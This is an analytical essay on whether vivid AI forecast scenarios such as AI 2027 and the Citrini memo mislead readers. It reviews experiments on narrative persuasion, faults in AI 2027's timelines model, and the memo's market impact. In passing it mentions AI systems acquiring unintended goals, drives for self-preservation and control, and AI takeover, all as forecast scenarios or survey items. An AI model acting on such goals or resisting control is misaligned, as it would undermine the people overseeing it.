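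Students who reported being more absorbed in the story gave answers closer to it. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half scored 11.35 on the two violence questions combined and the less absorbed half scored 10.26, a difference of about one option on one question. The gap was slightly smaller in the next two experiments, which had 69 and 274 students. These questions are unusually relevant to AI scenarios because they ask how often something happens, which is close to how probable it is.

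However, Green and Brock could only observe who became absorbed in this story, because telling students to read it like an actor preparing for a role, or to look for difficult words, had no reliable effect on absorption. Some of the students looking for difficult words said they got caught up in the plot anyway. The more absorbed readers may therefore have differed from the others in some way that also affected their beliefs. To check, Green and Brock measured 50 students' beliefs several weeks before the students read the story. Those earlier beliefs didn't predict absorption, and the more absorbed readers changed their minds more about psychiatric patients and justice. Green and Brock don't report a similar change in beliefs about how frequent violence is.

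In the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half between ten and eleven. This could mean that absorbed readers argue less, or that readers who keep noticing false notes find it hard to become absorbed. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard circled no more passages than the rest, so enjoying hard thinking may not protect readers much.

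The fourth experiment is the best evidence that absorption in a story changes readers' beliefs. Students read a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog, stranded on an ice floe, who each resist the urge to kill the other. Half looked for words too difficult for a nine-year-old as they read, and this time the task did make them less absorbed. They agreed less with the story's ideas about loyalty and friendship, scoring 4.65 on a seven-point scale against 4.86 for the students who read normally. People who had not read the story scored 4.50. The students who looked for difficult words also remembered slightly less of the plot. The difference in beliefs remained significant when Green and Brock adjusted for one measure of memory, but not when they adjusted for the other.

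The causal evidence is about values, and the evidence on frequencies is only correlational. Both are consistent with the claim that an absorbing story makes people overestimate probabilities, but neither strongly supports it.

### When the label says fiction

Green and Brock told some students that the murder story came from a newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. In the third experiment, they told another group it was a doctor's dream. The label didn't affect how absorbed the students became, and it had little or no effect on their beliefs. Among students who remembered the label correctly, a few differences appeared, but they didn't consistently favour fact or fiction.

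Many students had forgotten whether their story was labelled a "historical account" or a "short story". In the third experiment, 91 gave the wrong answer when asked whether the story was true. In the fourth, students had to circle the correct label before reading, and nearly all remembered it afterwards. The two groups still ended up with much the same beliefs.

This looks bad for disclaimers, but the students may have been more sensible than they seem. A story labelled as fiction has invented events, but its writer may still be right about how the world works, and a novelist may understand loyalty better than a historian does. A single real murder is almost no evidence of how often such murders happen in a country of hundreds of millions of people, so a careful reader would have barely changed her estimate under either label.

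The Citrini memo's opening words, "a scenario, not a prediction", also differ from a "fiction" label because they mean that the firm is not vouching for the likelihood of the events, whereas "fiction" means only that the events did not happen. Green and Brock's results are a reason to doubt that one line at the top of a gripping text will have much effect on readers' beliefs, but their experiments did not test a line like Citrini's.

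### False facts two weeks later

A story can persuade people without misleading them. For example, one that gets people to attend cancer screening may have corrected a mistake. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested whether a story could mislead readers by including statements they knew to be false.

In one experiment, 58 people in Cologne read a 19-page story about a student's kidnapping, with a love story added to make it more like literature. Its characters make 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. Depending on the version, a character might say that exercise strengthens your heart and lungs or that it weakens them. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Half of all the participants rated their agreement with the claims straight away, and the other half two weeks later.

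People who had read a false statement agreed less with the truth than the control group did. On a nine-point scale, the difference was 0.34 points when Appel and Richter asked immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. True statements had no clear effect, presumably because most people already believed them. Immediately after reading, people were also less sure of their answers about the false statements than about the true ones, but this difference had mostly disappeared two weeks later.

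Appel and Richter call the growth over time a "sleeper effect". They suggest that readers at first discount what they read because they know it came from a novel, but later remember the claim and forget where they found it. This is plausible, but Appel and Richter did not test it or measure whether the more absorbed readers changed their minds more.

The growth is also less certain than the initial effect. Different people answered at each date, about 29 in each group, and a rise from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error. Appel and Richter's test of the growth was significant partly because agreement with the true statements rose a little over the same period. The experiment shows fairly clearly that false claims made in passing can affect readers' beliefs and that the effect doesn't vanish within two weeks.

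AI 2027 could easily cause this kind of confusion, because it mixes real research with invented events. A year later, a reader might remember that China had gathered its AI companies' chips into one national project, but forget that she read it in a scenario. She could correct that error by looking it up, because it is about the present. A belief about how AI systems will behave in ten years is harder to correct, because nobody can tell her today whether it is false. For the same reason, an experiment like Appel and Richter's can't show whether AI 2027 has misled her about it.

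Their results do suggest that readers absorbed in a story are poor at rejecting its false claims. If readers come to believe false statements about exercise from a story, despite a lifetime of hearing the opposite, they will probably also believe mistaken ideas about superintelligence. How much a story improves or harms their understanding will then depend mostly on how much its writers know.

### How large the effects are

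*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and 40 studies of attitudes, with 7,132. The average correlation between exposure to a story and agreement with it was 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes. It was 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though the last figure comes from only five studies. The evidence was mixed on whether a story's being fictional changed its effect.

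A correlation of 0.17 amounts to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people who read the story and people who didn't, when the two groups are the same size. If you picked one reader and one non-reader at random, the reader's beliefs would be closer to the story about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. A single story typically changes the average opinion a little and leaves most people's opinions roughly unchanged.

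Braddock and Dillard included experiments in which the comparison group read nothing relevant. Such experiments can show that a story persuades people, but not that it persuades them more than a plain argument would.

Stories have a much smaller advantage in direct comparisons. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found an overall correlation of 0.063 between getting a story and being persuaded. By the same calculation as before, the person who got the story would be closer to its message than the person who didn't about 54% of the time. Stories in audio and video had a significant effect, but printed stories did not.

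Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, reviewed 14 experiments that compared one story with one non-narrative message and measured the effects both immediately and later. The stories changed attitudes and intentions more than the non-narrative messages did at both measurements, and they also had more effect on behaviour at the later one. The two kinds of message did not differ in their effects on beliefs, but the review had only 16 comparisons of beliefs at the first measurement and 19 at the second, so it could have missed a small difference.

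Stories may even be less effective than statistics at changing beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a 2015 meta-analysis, reports that statistical evidence had a stronger influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narrative evidence had a stronger influence on intentions. It suggests that this is because beliefs depend more on thinking and intentions more on feeling.

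Other reviews find stories more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025) examined 30 systematic reviews and concluded that stories have an advantage overall, but that the evidence is mixed when they are compared with statistics. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narrative evidence raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act, and that video strengthened the effect on risk perception. Perceived risk is closer to probability than most outcomes in this research, but questions about risk often combine a harm's likelihood with its severity and how much it worries people.

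Stories seem to have little or no advantage over plain messages in changing beliefs like the one that companies will automate AI research within a few years. If this holds for AI scenarios, the charts and arguments published with AI 2027 may have changed readers' estimates as much as the plot did, and the plot may have done more to make readers want to act.

Stories can also attract more readers than reports do, a large effect that none of these experiments could detect because researchers assigned participants what to read. Far fewer people would have chosen to read AI 2027 as a technical report, and the US vice president probably would not have been among them. Even if a story changes each reader's mind no more than a report would, it can change many more minds in total.

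### Vividness without a story

Vividness is separate from storytelling. Vivid information is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vividness in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found surprisingly little evidence that it makes information more persuasive. Messages with colourful language or pictures were mostly no more persuasive than plainer versions. The clearest exception was that a single case history often influenced people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson thought this might be more because people neglect statistics than because vivid cases are especially persuasive.

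*Revealing the Elusive Effects of Vividness*, a more recent meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola (2016), did find that vivid messages were more persuasive on average. This needn't contradict the earlier conclusion, because small experiments often miss a modest effect that pooling their results can reveal.

The exception for case histories matters for AI scenarios because a scenario is a single detailed case. Appel and Richter describe a 1994 study in which Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann gave people correct general information about the consequences of carjacking, along with descriptions of particular incidents. The incidents distorted people's impressions, more so after a week than immediately. The researchers knew the true figures, so they could tell that the impressions were wrong. Nobody has true figures for the consequences of superintelligence, and a reader of AI 2027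 has only the one example.

In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (2010), Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke found that people judged statements more likely to be true when they were worded concretely rather than abstractly, even though the content was the same. To make up an example, "Workers are pouring the foundations of the data centre" might seem truer than "Construction of the data centre is in progress".

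Rewording a claim without changing its content does not affect its probability, whereas adding a detail does. Good editing could therefore make a forecast seem more credible even though the forecasters had learned nothing new. Alexander's rewriting of AI 2027 was an edit of this kind.

Hansen and Wänke also found that the effect depended on whether the wording fitted the reader's frame of mind, so concrete language won't always seem truer. Their statements were also trivia rather than forecasts. Someone who doesn't know whether a piece of trivia is true has little to go on except how it sounds, but a reader who already has a view on when AI will automate research has much better reasons to believe or doubt a forecast, so its wording should matter less to her.

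### Stories about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on a more personal kind of story. They built a system that helps people write about their own lives in a possible future. A participant first answers questions about her circumstances. A language model then writes an opening, works out how that future might affect her, and offers short continuations whenever she pauses, which she can accept, change or ignore.

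In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, one group used the system to write for about six minutes about a medical appointment that was 14 months away because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, the group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared this group with two others. One read an expert's story on the same topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

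| Topic | Compared with | Psychological closeness | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Psychological closeness is how near a risk feels to one's own life. Participants rated, for example, how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them personally. They also answered policy questions, such as how much the government should spend and, for satellites, whether they would vote against someone who wanted to cut the funding.

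Writing the story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people's opinions about satellites were less settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites over the previous two years. In the science experiment, writing the story changed the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story, but hardly changed the attitudes of those who knew more. The researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

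AI gets a lot of news coverage, which suggests that a scenario would do little to change people's general attitude to it. But few people have a settled opinion on whether a government should slow down automated AI research, so a story could more easily influence their views on that.

Neither experiment was about the future of AI, and neither asked people how likely the event was. The second omission matters because someone can support a policy more strongly without thinking the danger is more likely. Suppose a woman puts the chance of a major satellite attack within ten years at 5% and assumes it would only interrupt her television for an afternoon. While writing her story, she realises that it would also stop card payments and navigation. She now wants the government to spend more on protecting satellites, but she still puts the chance at 5%. Her old attitude was the mistaken one, because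 she hadn't understood what the attack would do.

Some participants described learning something like this. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the useful comments on what had worked were about everyday dependence on satellites, and many of those mentioned payments. A reader of AI 2027 could likewise become more worried because she understands for the first time what it would mean for an AI to run the army and the civil service. She might also come to think the story's events more likely without any change in her politics, for instance if she thinks no government could prevent them.

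The comments also show a drawback of specific detail. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the 14-month wait helped some people picture the effects of the funding cuts but led others to reject the story, including one participant who thought the wait unrealistic for something as serious as cancer. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and someone called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". So a precise figure can raise some readers' confidence and lower others', and an average over both groups would not show this. Yet the satellite stories drew more complaints about plausibility than the science stories and still changed attitudes more.

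A personal story can also draw attention away from the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the comments on what had gone wrong came from people who had focused on their own predicament and thought less about funding in general. Most AI scenarios have the opposite emphasis. AI 2027 is largely about companies and governments, and it contains little about the daily life of a nurse or a bus driver. If closeness is what changes attitudes, the Citrini memo's story of lost white-collar jobs may affect office workers more than one about stolen model weights.

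Both experiments measured attitudes immediately after the task, so the effects may fade. They also compared one kind of story with another. They found that helping to write a story about yourself can change your attitudes more than reading one about someone else, but they didn't test whether stories change people's minds more than arguments do.

### A test on AI experts

One experiment did use part of a well-known essay about the future of AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with expertise in AI. About two-thirds were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the same statements again.

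The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four texts. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future. Another was an essay on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The third was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies. The last, a WIRED article on preventing the misuse of AI, served as the baseline because it didn't mention existential risk.

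After reading, the experts were slightly more concerned about AI, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and no text clearly had a larger effect than the others. They rated Russell's essay the most convincing. Asked what was wrong with their text, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predictions based on "OOM-level improvements" (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) and compared them to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's extrapolations. This expert was almost certainly referring to Aschenbrenner. These critics argued with a vivid scenario, which absorbed readers tend not to do, according to transportation theory.

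Field takes the results as a sign that experts have coherent worldviews that a short text won't change. That may be true, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Asking the same people before and after makes a test more sensitive, but the experiment could still easily have missed an effect of about 0.35, the average in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis.

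The sample may also have been unusual, since only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. Those who did were experts, and many already had opinions on the subject. The As-If Machine results suggest that newcomers would be easier to influence. The passages took less than five minutes to read, which left readers little time to become absorbed, and Situational Awareness is mostly argument anyway.

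Field didn't ask for probabilities either, though some of the nine statements came close, such as the claim that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Others combined a forecast with a judgment about what matters. An expert who disagrees that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about" might think it will arrive in five years, or that it will take fifty but we should worry now.

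None of these experiments used AI 2027 or AI in Context's video about it. The two would need to be tested separately, because the health studies found an effect for audio and video but not for print, and a viewer can't skim the plot and go straight to the charts as a reader can.

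## How AI 2027 and the Citrini memo signalled their certainty

The signs of confidence in AI 2027 come first. The title includes a year, and the team's description for search engines is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". The opening sentence predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In the next sentence, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their "best guess" about what that might look like. They predict that the impact will be huge and guess at how it will come about, but someone reading quickly could take the whole story as a prediction.

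AI 2027 expresses most of its doubt in boxes under the introduction and in the footnotes. In one box, the team admits that it set itself an "impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go. In another, it says the scenario is "one of many possible futures". The boxes also list the writers' credentials, such as Lifland's first place on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That is a fair reason to listen to him, though nobody has a track record of forecasting superintelligence.

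AI 2027 has a panel of numerical forecasts beside the story that changes as the reader scrolls. An early chapter charts the computing power needed to train three AI systems: 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for Agent-1. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are real, while Agent-1 belongs to the fictional company OpenBrain, but the chart gives each a single number in the same format. The team had worked hard on its forecasts of computing power and was much less sure of other things, such as what an AI's goals would be. A panel of numbers makes such differences hard to see, because a careful extrapolation and a rough guess look the same in it.

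### The year in the title

The team's modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027, but this was not its median. The median can be much later than the mode because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades from now. The table illustrates this with an invented forecast.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
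|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 10% | 13% |
| 2027 | 18% | 31% |
| 2028 | 15% | 46% |
| 2029 | 11% | 57% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 43% | – |

The modal year is 2027 and the median is 2029. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year, even though she thinks there is a 69% chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year.

AI 2027's stated goal of "predictive accuracy" could justify different years in the title. 2027 is the best choice if accuracy means naming exactly the right year, because it is the most likely single year, but the median is better if accuracy means keeping the average error small. A reader who sees "2027" on the cover can't tell which kind of accuracy the team meant, and will probably assume that the team expects AGI by then.

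On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027's front page "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". In January 2026 they published a post correcting news reports about their updated timelines. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the post, they said they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

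A diligent reader could have found AI 2027's uncertainty in its timelines supplement in April 2025. The supplement opens with a chart of three forecasts for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do everything an AI company's best programmer can, but faster and more cheaply. Marcus noticed that only one of the three forecasters put the chance of this by 2027 at 50% or more, and that all three allowed for dates beyond 2050. But he was looking for weaknesses, and he called the supplement "hidden".

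### Why there are two endings

AI 2027 has a second ending partly to signal uncertainty. Lifland told AXRP that the team was "a bit worried" that with only one ending, people would overestimate the team's confidence in it. The team also wanted to know what success might look like.

AI 2027's two endings signal uncertainty about whether humanity survives, but not about when AI takes over AI research, since that happens before the story splits. The endings are given similar standing, so a reader can't tell from them that the team thought the race ending more likely. The team also tried for a while to write a good ending that would work even if aligning AI took much longer than a pause of two or three months, but couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic. The good ending they published depends on a quick fix that happens to work, so a reader who thinks the two endings are equally likely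 will be more hopeful than the team was.

The two endings didn't signal much uncertainty to Marcus either. He complained that the scenario lacked alternatives and acknowledged the two endings only in a footnote to that complaint, which says that his comments are about the darker one.

### Thriller and research paper

Marcus thinks AI 2027 gets authority it hasn't earned by combining two kinds of writing. It reads like a thriller but has the interactive graphs and citations of a scientific report, which he compares to Michael Crichton's novels. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the literary techniques. One is to switch from technology to politics when an explanation is due. When the powerful Agent-3 arrives, the story moves to the president and his advisers, who have seen an early version and agree that AGI is probably imminent. Their alarm makes Agent-3 seem real, but the opinions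 of fictional characters aren't evidence that anyone could build it. Another is to begin in fairly neutral language and later describe the AI systems in more human and emotional terms.

Marcus also objects to how the agents improve. In AI 2027, Agent-2 gets smarter every day because data centres full of its copies produce synthetic training data. Marcus accepts that this works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. He doesn't see how it would work for a question whose answer nobody can check, such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

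Some of this is unavoidable. Anyone who writes about a future invention has to leave out how it works, because nobody knows yet. The president's briefing may also be a reasonable guess about how governments will learn of such systems. But a story that skips the invention needs other evidence for expecting it in 2027, and the obvious place to look is the research supplements. Marcus calls the one on superhuman coding thoughtful, but he objects that it shows at most that such a coder *could* arrive in 2027, and that the plot depends on many other things as well.

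A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym was much harsher about that supplement. In June 2025, after reading the model's code, the physicist concluded that it was a shoddy toy model, and that attaching it to a gripping short story had led people to take both too seriously, with some even basing life decisions on them. Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 site in its first few weeks. Many of them would have seen that there was code, though few can have read it.

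### Inside the timelines model

The simpler of the team's two models is based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI has a time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The model starts with a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, then calculates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder.

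In the version that the physicist attacked most, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. These times add up to a finite total even if the doublings never stop:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting point. If AI systems could only manage 15-nanosecond tasks today, the horizon would still become infinite after 45 months. It would take about 44 months to reach the actual starting point of 15 minutes, then go from there to infinity in the last month.

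The full model is less extreme because it also gives weight to slower curves. When someone changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the team's own code, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that this test changes one input when it should change two. They think that doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, so if AI systems could only manage nanosecond-long tasks, each doubling would now take much longer. This answers the nanosecond example well, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months instead of 45. The original model used exactly 10% in every simulation with this curve, which left out any uncertainty about the figure. A later version used a range of values.

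Another fault was a plain mistake, which the team accepted. The model assumes that AI tools speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's estimate, 8.5 by the time there is a superhuman coder. He meant the extra speed, the part above 1, to grow by equal proportions from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through that growth, the factor should have been 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. The code instead applied equal proportions to the whole factor, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Simulated AI research therefore sped up far too early. The physicist had noticed that something was wrong by running the model backwards, which gave a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, implying that AI tools slowed researchers down at that time.

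Fixing this error alone made Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. With the other corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the date moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team said that 30% was still a serious possibility, which is true, but the outcome had gone from more likely than not to less likely than not. The team paid each critic $500.

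The physicist also found that a chart in AI 2027, which its writers had shared elsewhere too, was not an output of the model. The chart showed a curve rising smoothly toward superhuman coding, and its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. Lifland agreed that the chart didn't represent a typical run, apologised, and promised to fix it. Of all the faults, this one is the most likely to have misled ordinary readers, because someone who saw a new AI system land on the curve would naturally think that the model had made a successful prediction.

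### What the supplements were for

Lifland told AXRP that the team began AI 2027 in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median, and did the timelines forecast late in the work. By his account, the model did not produce the date in the title, although the dispute partly depends on the assumption that it did. He described the timelines forecast and the takeoff forecast (how fast AI improves once it automates research) as mainly "an explanation of our reasoning", though the takeoff forecast did affect how far apart the story's milestones are. The forecasts of computing power and AI goals had more influence, because the team did them first and used the results in the story.

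A mistake in the timelines model's code doesn't refute AI 2027's date, which didn't come from the model. The model also isn't separate evidence for the date, because the experts who guessed 2027 chose its inputs. A reader who thinks the model confirmed their guess is counting much the same judgment twice. The model did influence what the team believed, though. Lifland said it was a large part of why Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028.

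Lifland defended the front page as careful and pointed out that it never claims to rest on simple extrapolation. He conceded that the timelines supplement didn't say prominently how much it relied on the forecasters' own estimates. He had thought that three very different forecasts at the top would make this clear. He was also reluctant to add a warning because he feared it would lead people outside the forecasting community to dismiss a model he considered informative, though he admitted that this might be motivated reasoning. His worry is reasonable, since a warning can also mislead readers if it makes them ignore useful evidence. But people did not ignore the story, and a plain sentence such as "we chose these numbers by judgment" would have disclosed a fact that the charts obscured.

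### Exact figures from June 2028

The Citrini memo, circulated as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026), says before its story begins that it is "a scenario, not a prediction." The dateline that follows gives two dates, 22 February 2026 and 30 June 2028, and from then on the memo treats the later one as today.

The Citrini memo opens with the news that unemployment "printed 10.2% this morning, a 0.3% upside surprise". Economists in the story had therefore expected 9.9%, so the memo includes an invented forecast as well as an invented result. Share prices fall 2% on the news. The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* picks out another example, in which ServiceNow, a real software firm, loses 15% of its contracts and its share price falls 18% by October 2026.

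The Citrini memo gives unemployment in June 2028 to a tenth of a percentage point, although nobody could know it that precisely and Citrini Research didn't claim to. The decimal follows the format of official unemployment figures and makes the memo sound like a real investment memo. In a real memo, though, an exact figure usually means that somebody has measured something. A range such as "9% to 12%" would have better reflected what Citrini knew, but it would have ruined the pretence that June 2028 had already happened.

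The columnist in The Business Times accuses the firm of using its label as "wiggle room" to make improbable claims without having to defend them. The accusation has some merit, because people will remember the memo as a remarkable forecast if unemployment reaches 10%, while the firm can say it made no forecast if unemployment stays lower. But the label is also accurate, and a firm has to be able to discuss a danger while saying it thinks the danger is unlikely. The accusation would be stronger if the firm had privately expected the slump, or if it had said in some places how likely the slump was and used the label in others to avoid defending that estimate.

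The best-known rebuttal, by Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, treated the memo as a forecast anyway. According to Fortune, Flight answered it with current economic data. Such data can show that the slump hasn't begun, and perhaps that the economy isn't moving toward one, but not that a slump by 2028 is impossible. The memo's label implied only that one was possible. The Business Times quoted other critics who called the memo's conditions "extreme and improbable". The writers could have agreed, since they had described the subject as "left tail risks".

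### Other news on 23 February

The memo appeared on Substack on a Sunday. The next day, Monday 23 February 2026, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq Composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, or 822 points, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). A lot else had happened, so the memo may not account for the whole fall.

On the Friday, the US Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs. He announced a 10% tariff the same day and raised it to 15% the next. On the Monday, the European Parliament paused ratification of its trade deal with the United States. Before the New York market opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization* that shares in Asia and Europe had broadly fallen and S&P 500 futures were down 0.22%, which he attributed to the tariffs. Semafor's *Stocks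 fall on US tariff uncertainty* (2026) gave the same explanation for the whole day's fall.

In AI news unrelated to the memo, Anthropic announced that its Claude Code tool could automate much of the work of modernising programs in COBOL, an old language that many large organisations still depend on. This threatened a profitable business at IBM. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) attributes IBM's 13.1% fall that day to Anthropic's new tools, but The Business Times includes the fall, IBM's worst in 25 years, in the reaction to the memo. A column in TheStreet Pro distinguished the two events well, calling the memo speculation and Anthropic's announcement concrete.

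Which shares fell is evidence that the memo had some effect. Newsquawk (2026), a news service for traders, reported that the memo had named payments, software and private credit companies as especially exposed, and that all three sectors fell sharply. American Express fell 7.2%, which Trading Economics links to the memo's warning of mass unemployment. A tariff on imports doesn't obviously hurt a credit card company seven times as much as the average large firm. Another columnist in TheStreet Pro argued that the tariffs started that day's fall but fear of AI caused most of it.

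Even this evidence is weaker than it looks. PBS's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) says that investors "continued to punish" companies that AI might hurt, so the selling had begun before the memo. Some of these shares might have fallen on Monday without it. To separate the causes, an analyst would need to compare the companies in the memo with similar ones it left out, and check whether their share prices diverged before or after the Anthropic news. The memo probably contributed to the fall in payments shares, but its effect on the whole market could have been anything from trivial to substantial. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Fortune (2026), called the memo "one of the factors". The same Fortune article quotes a view from the Financial Times that investors in an expensive market were looking for an excuse to sell.

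### How little belief a 1% fall requires

Even if the memo caused all of the S&P 500's 1% fall, investors needn't have believed it. Newsquawk gives the index's peak in the story as 8,000, so a 38% fall would leave it at 4,960, roughly 30% below its level that February. If shares would be worth 30% less in Citrini's future than in the others investors had in mind, each percentage point of extra probability for that future should lower the price by 0.3%. An increase of just over three points, for example from 2% to a little over 5%, would lower it by 1%. If investors dislike risk, a smaller increase would be enough.

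So after that Monday, the average investor could still have been about 95% sure that nothing like the memo's scenario would happen. A trader who sold American Express that morning only because she expected others to sell might not have changed her mind about that at all.

Prediction markets measure belief more directly. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the markets count the scenario as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions hold before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The contract's writers had to decide which details mattered and how exact they needed to be, which the memo's writers had not done.

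### Designs that show the uncertainty

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, took another approach in *The future of AI*, which contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI automates its own research and improves quickly, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. CFG lists its assumptions before each story. Those for "Plateau" include a shortage of good training data, AI agents that lose track of long tasks, and investors who stop paying for huge data centres. A reader who doubts an assumption can see which story it affects without having to find it in the plot.

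CFG also published its method. The researchers began with 25 factors and kept nine, including whether a country or company is a clear front-runner. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They threw out those that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types of future.

CFG's scenarios show far more of the range of possible futures than AI 2027 does, but a reader could still misjudge the odds. CFG says that the scenarios are "not predictive" and gives no probabilities, so someone who sees a feature in half of them might wrongly assume that it has about a 50% chance. CFG chose the scenarios partly for usefulness. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted these because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because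 it considered them unlikely. CFG also makes a forecast in its key takeaways, where it calls futures without disruption "unlikely".

Even a list of assumptions can mislead slightly. "Plateau" lists among its assumptions that AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling despite huge increases in computing power. In one ending, a company makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model had used, and gets only modest gains. In the other, the same attempt works and AI progress takes off again, which contradicts the assumption.

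If a scenario gave a probability at every branch, readers would not have to guess the odds. Marcus wanted something like this and mentioned a decision tree. The table applies the idea to AI 2027's race ending. Its first figure is close to Lifland's corrected estimate, and the others are invented.

| Branch | Chance, given the branches before | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
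| A Chinese rival is only months behind | 60% | 18% |
| The AI acquires goals its makers never intended | 50% | 9% |
| The people in charge press on | 70% | 6% |

With these numbers, AI 2027's two endings have a combined probability of 9%. The largest branch, at 70%, is the one with no superhuman coder by the end of 2027, which the story never describes. A reader could hardly miss this in a table, but she could read all of AI 2027 without thinking about it.

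Branch probabilities also have drawbacks. The 50% in the third row looks as well supported as the 30% above it, but it isn't based on any model or data. The AI 2027 team would also have had to agree on the figures, and Lifland says its members had different probabilities for how the slowdown would turn out. The experiments on flea bites and headaches suggest that a column of small percentages may make some readers underrate a danger. Presenting a set of separate stories instead can lead people to assign probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock found in his scenario exercises.

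### How readers took the signals

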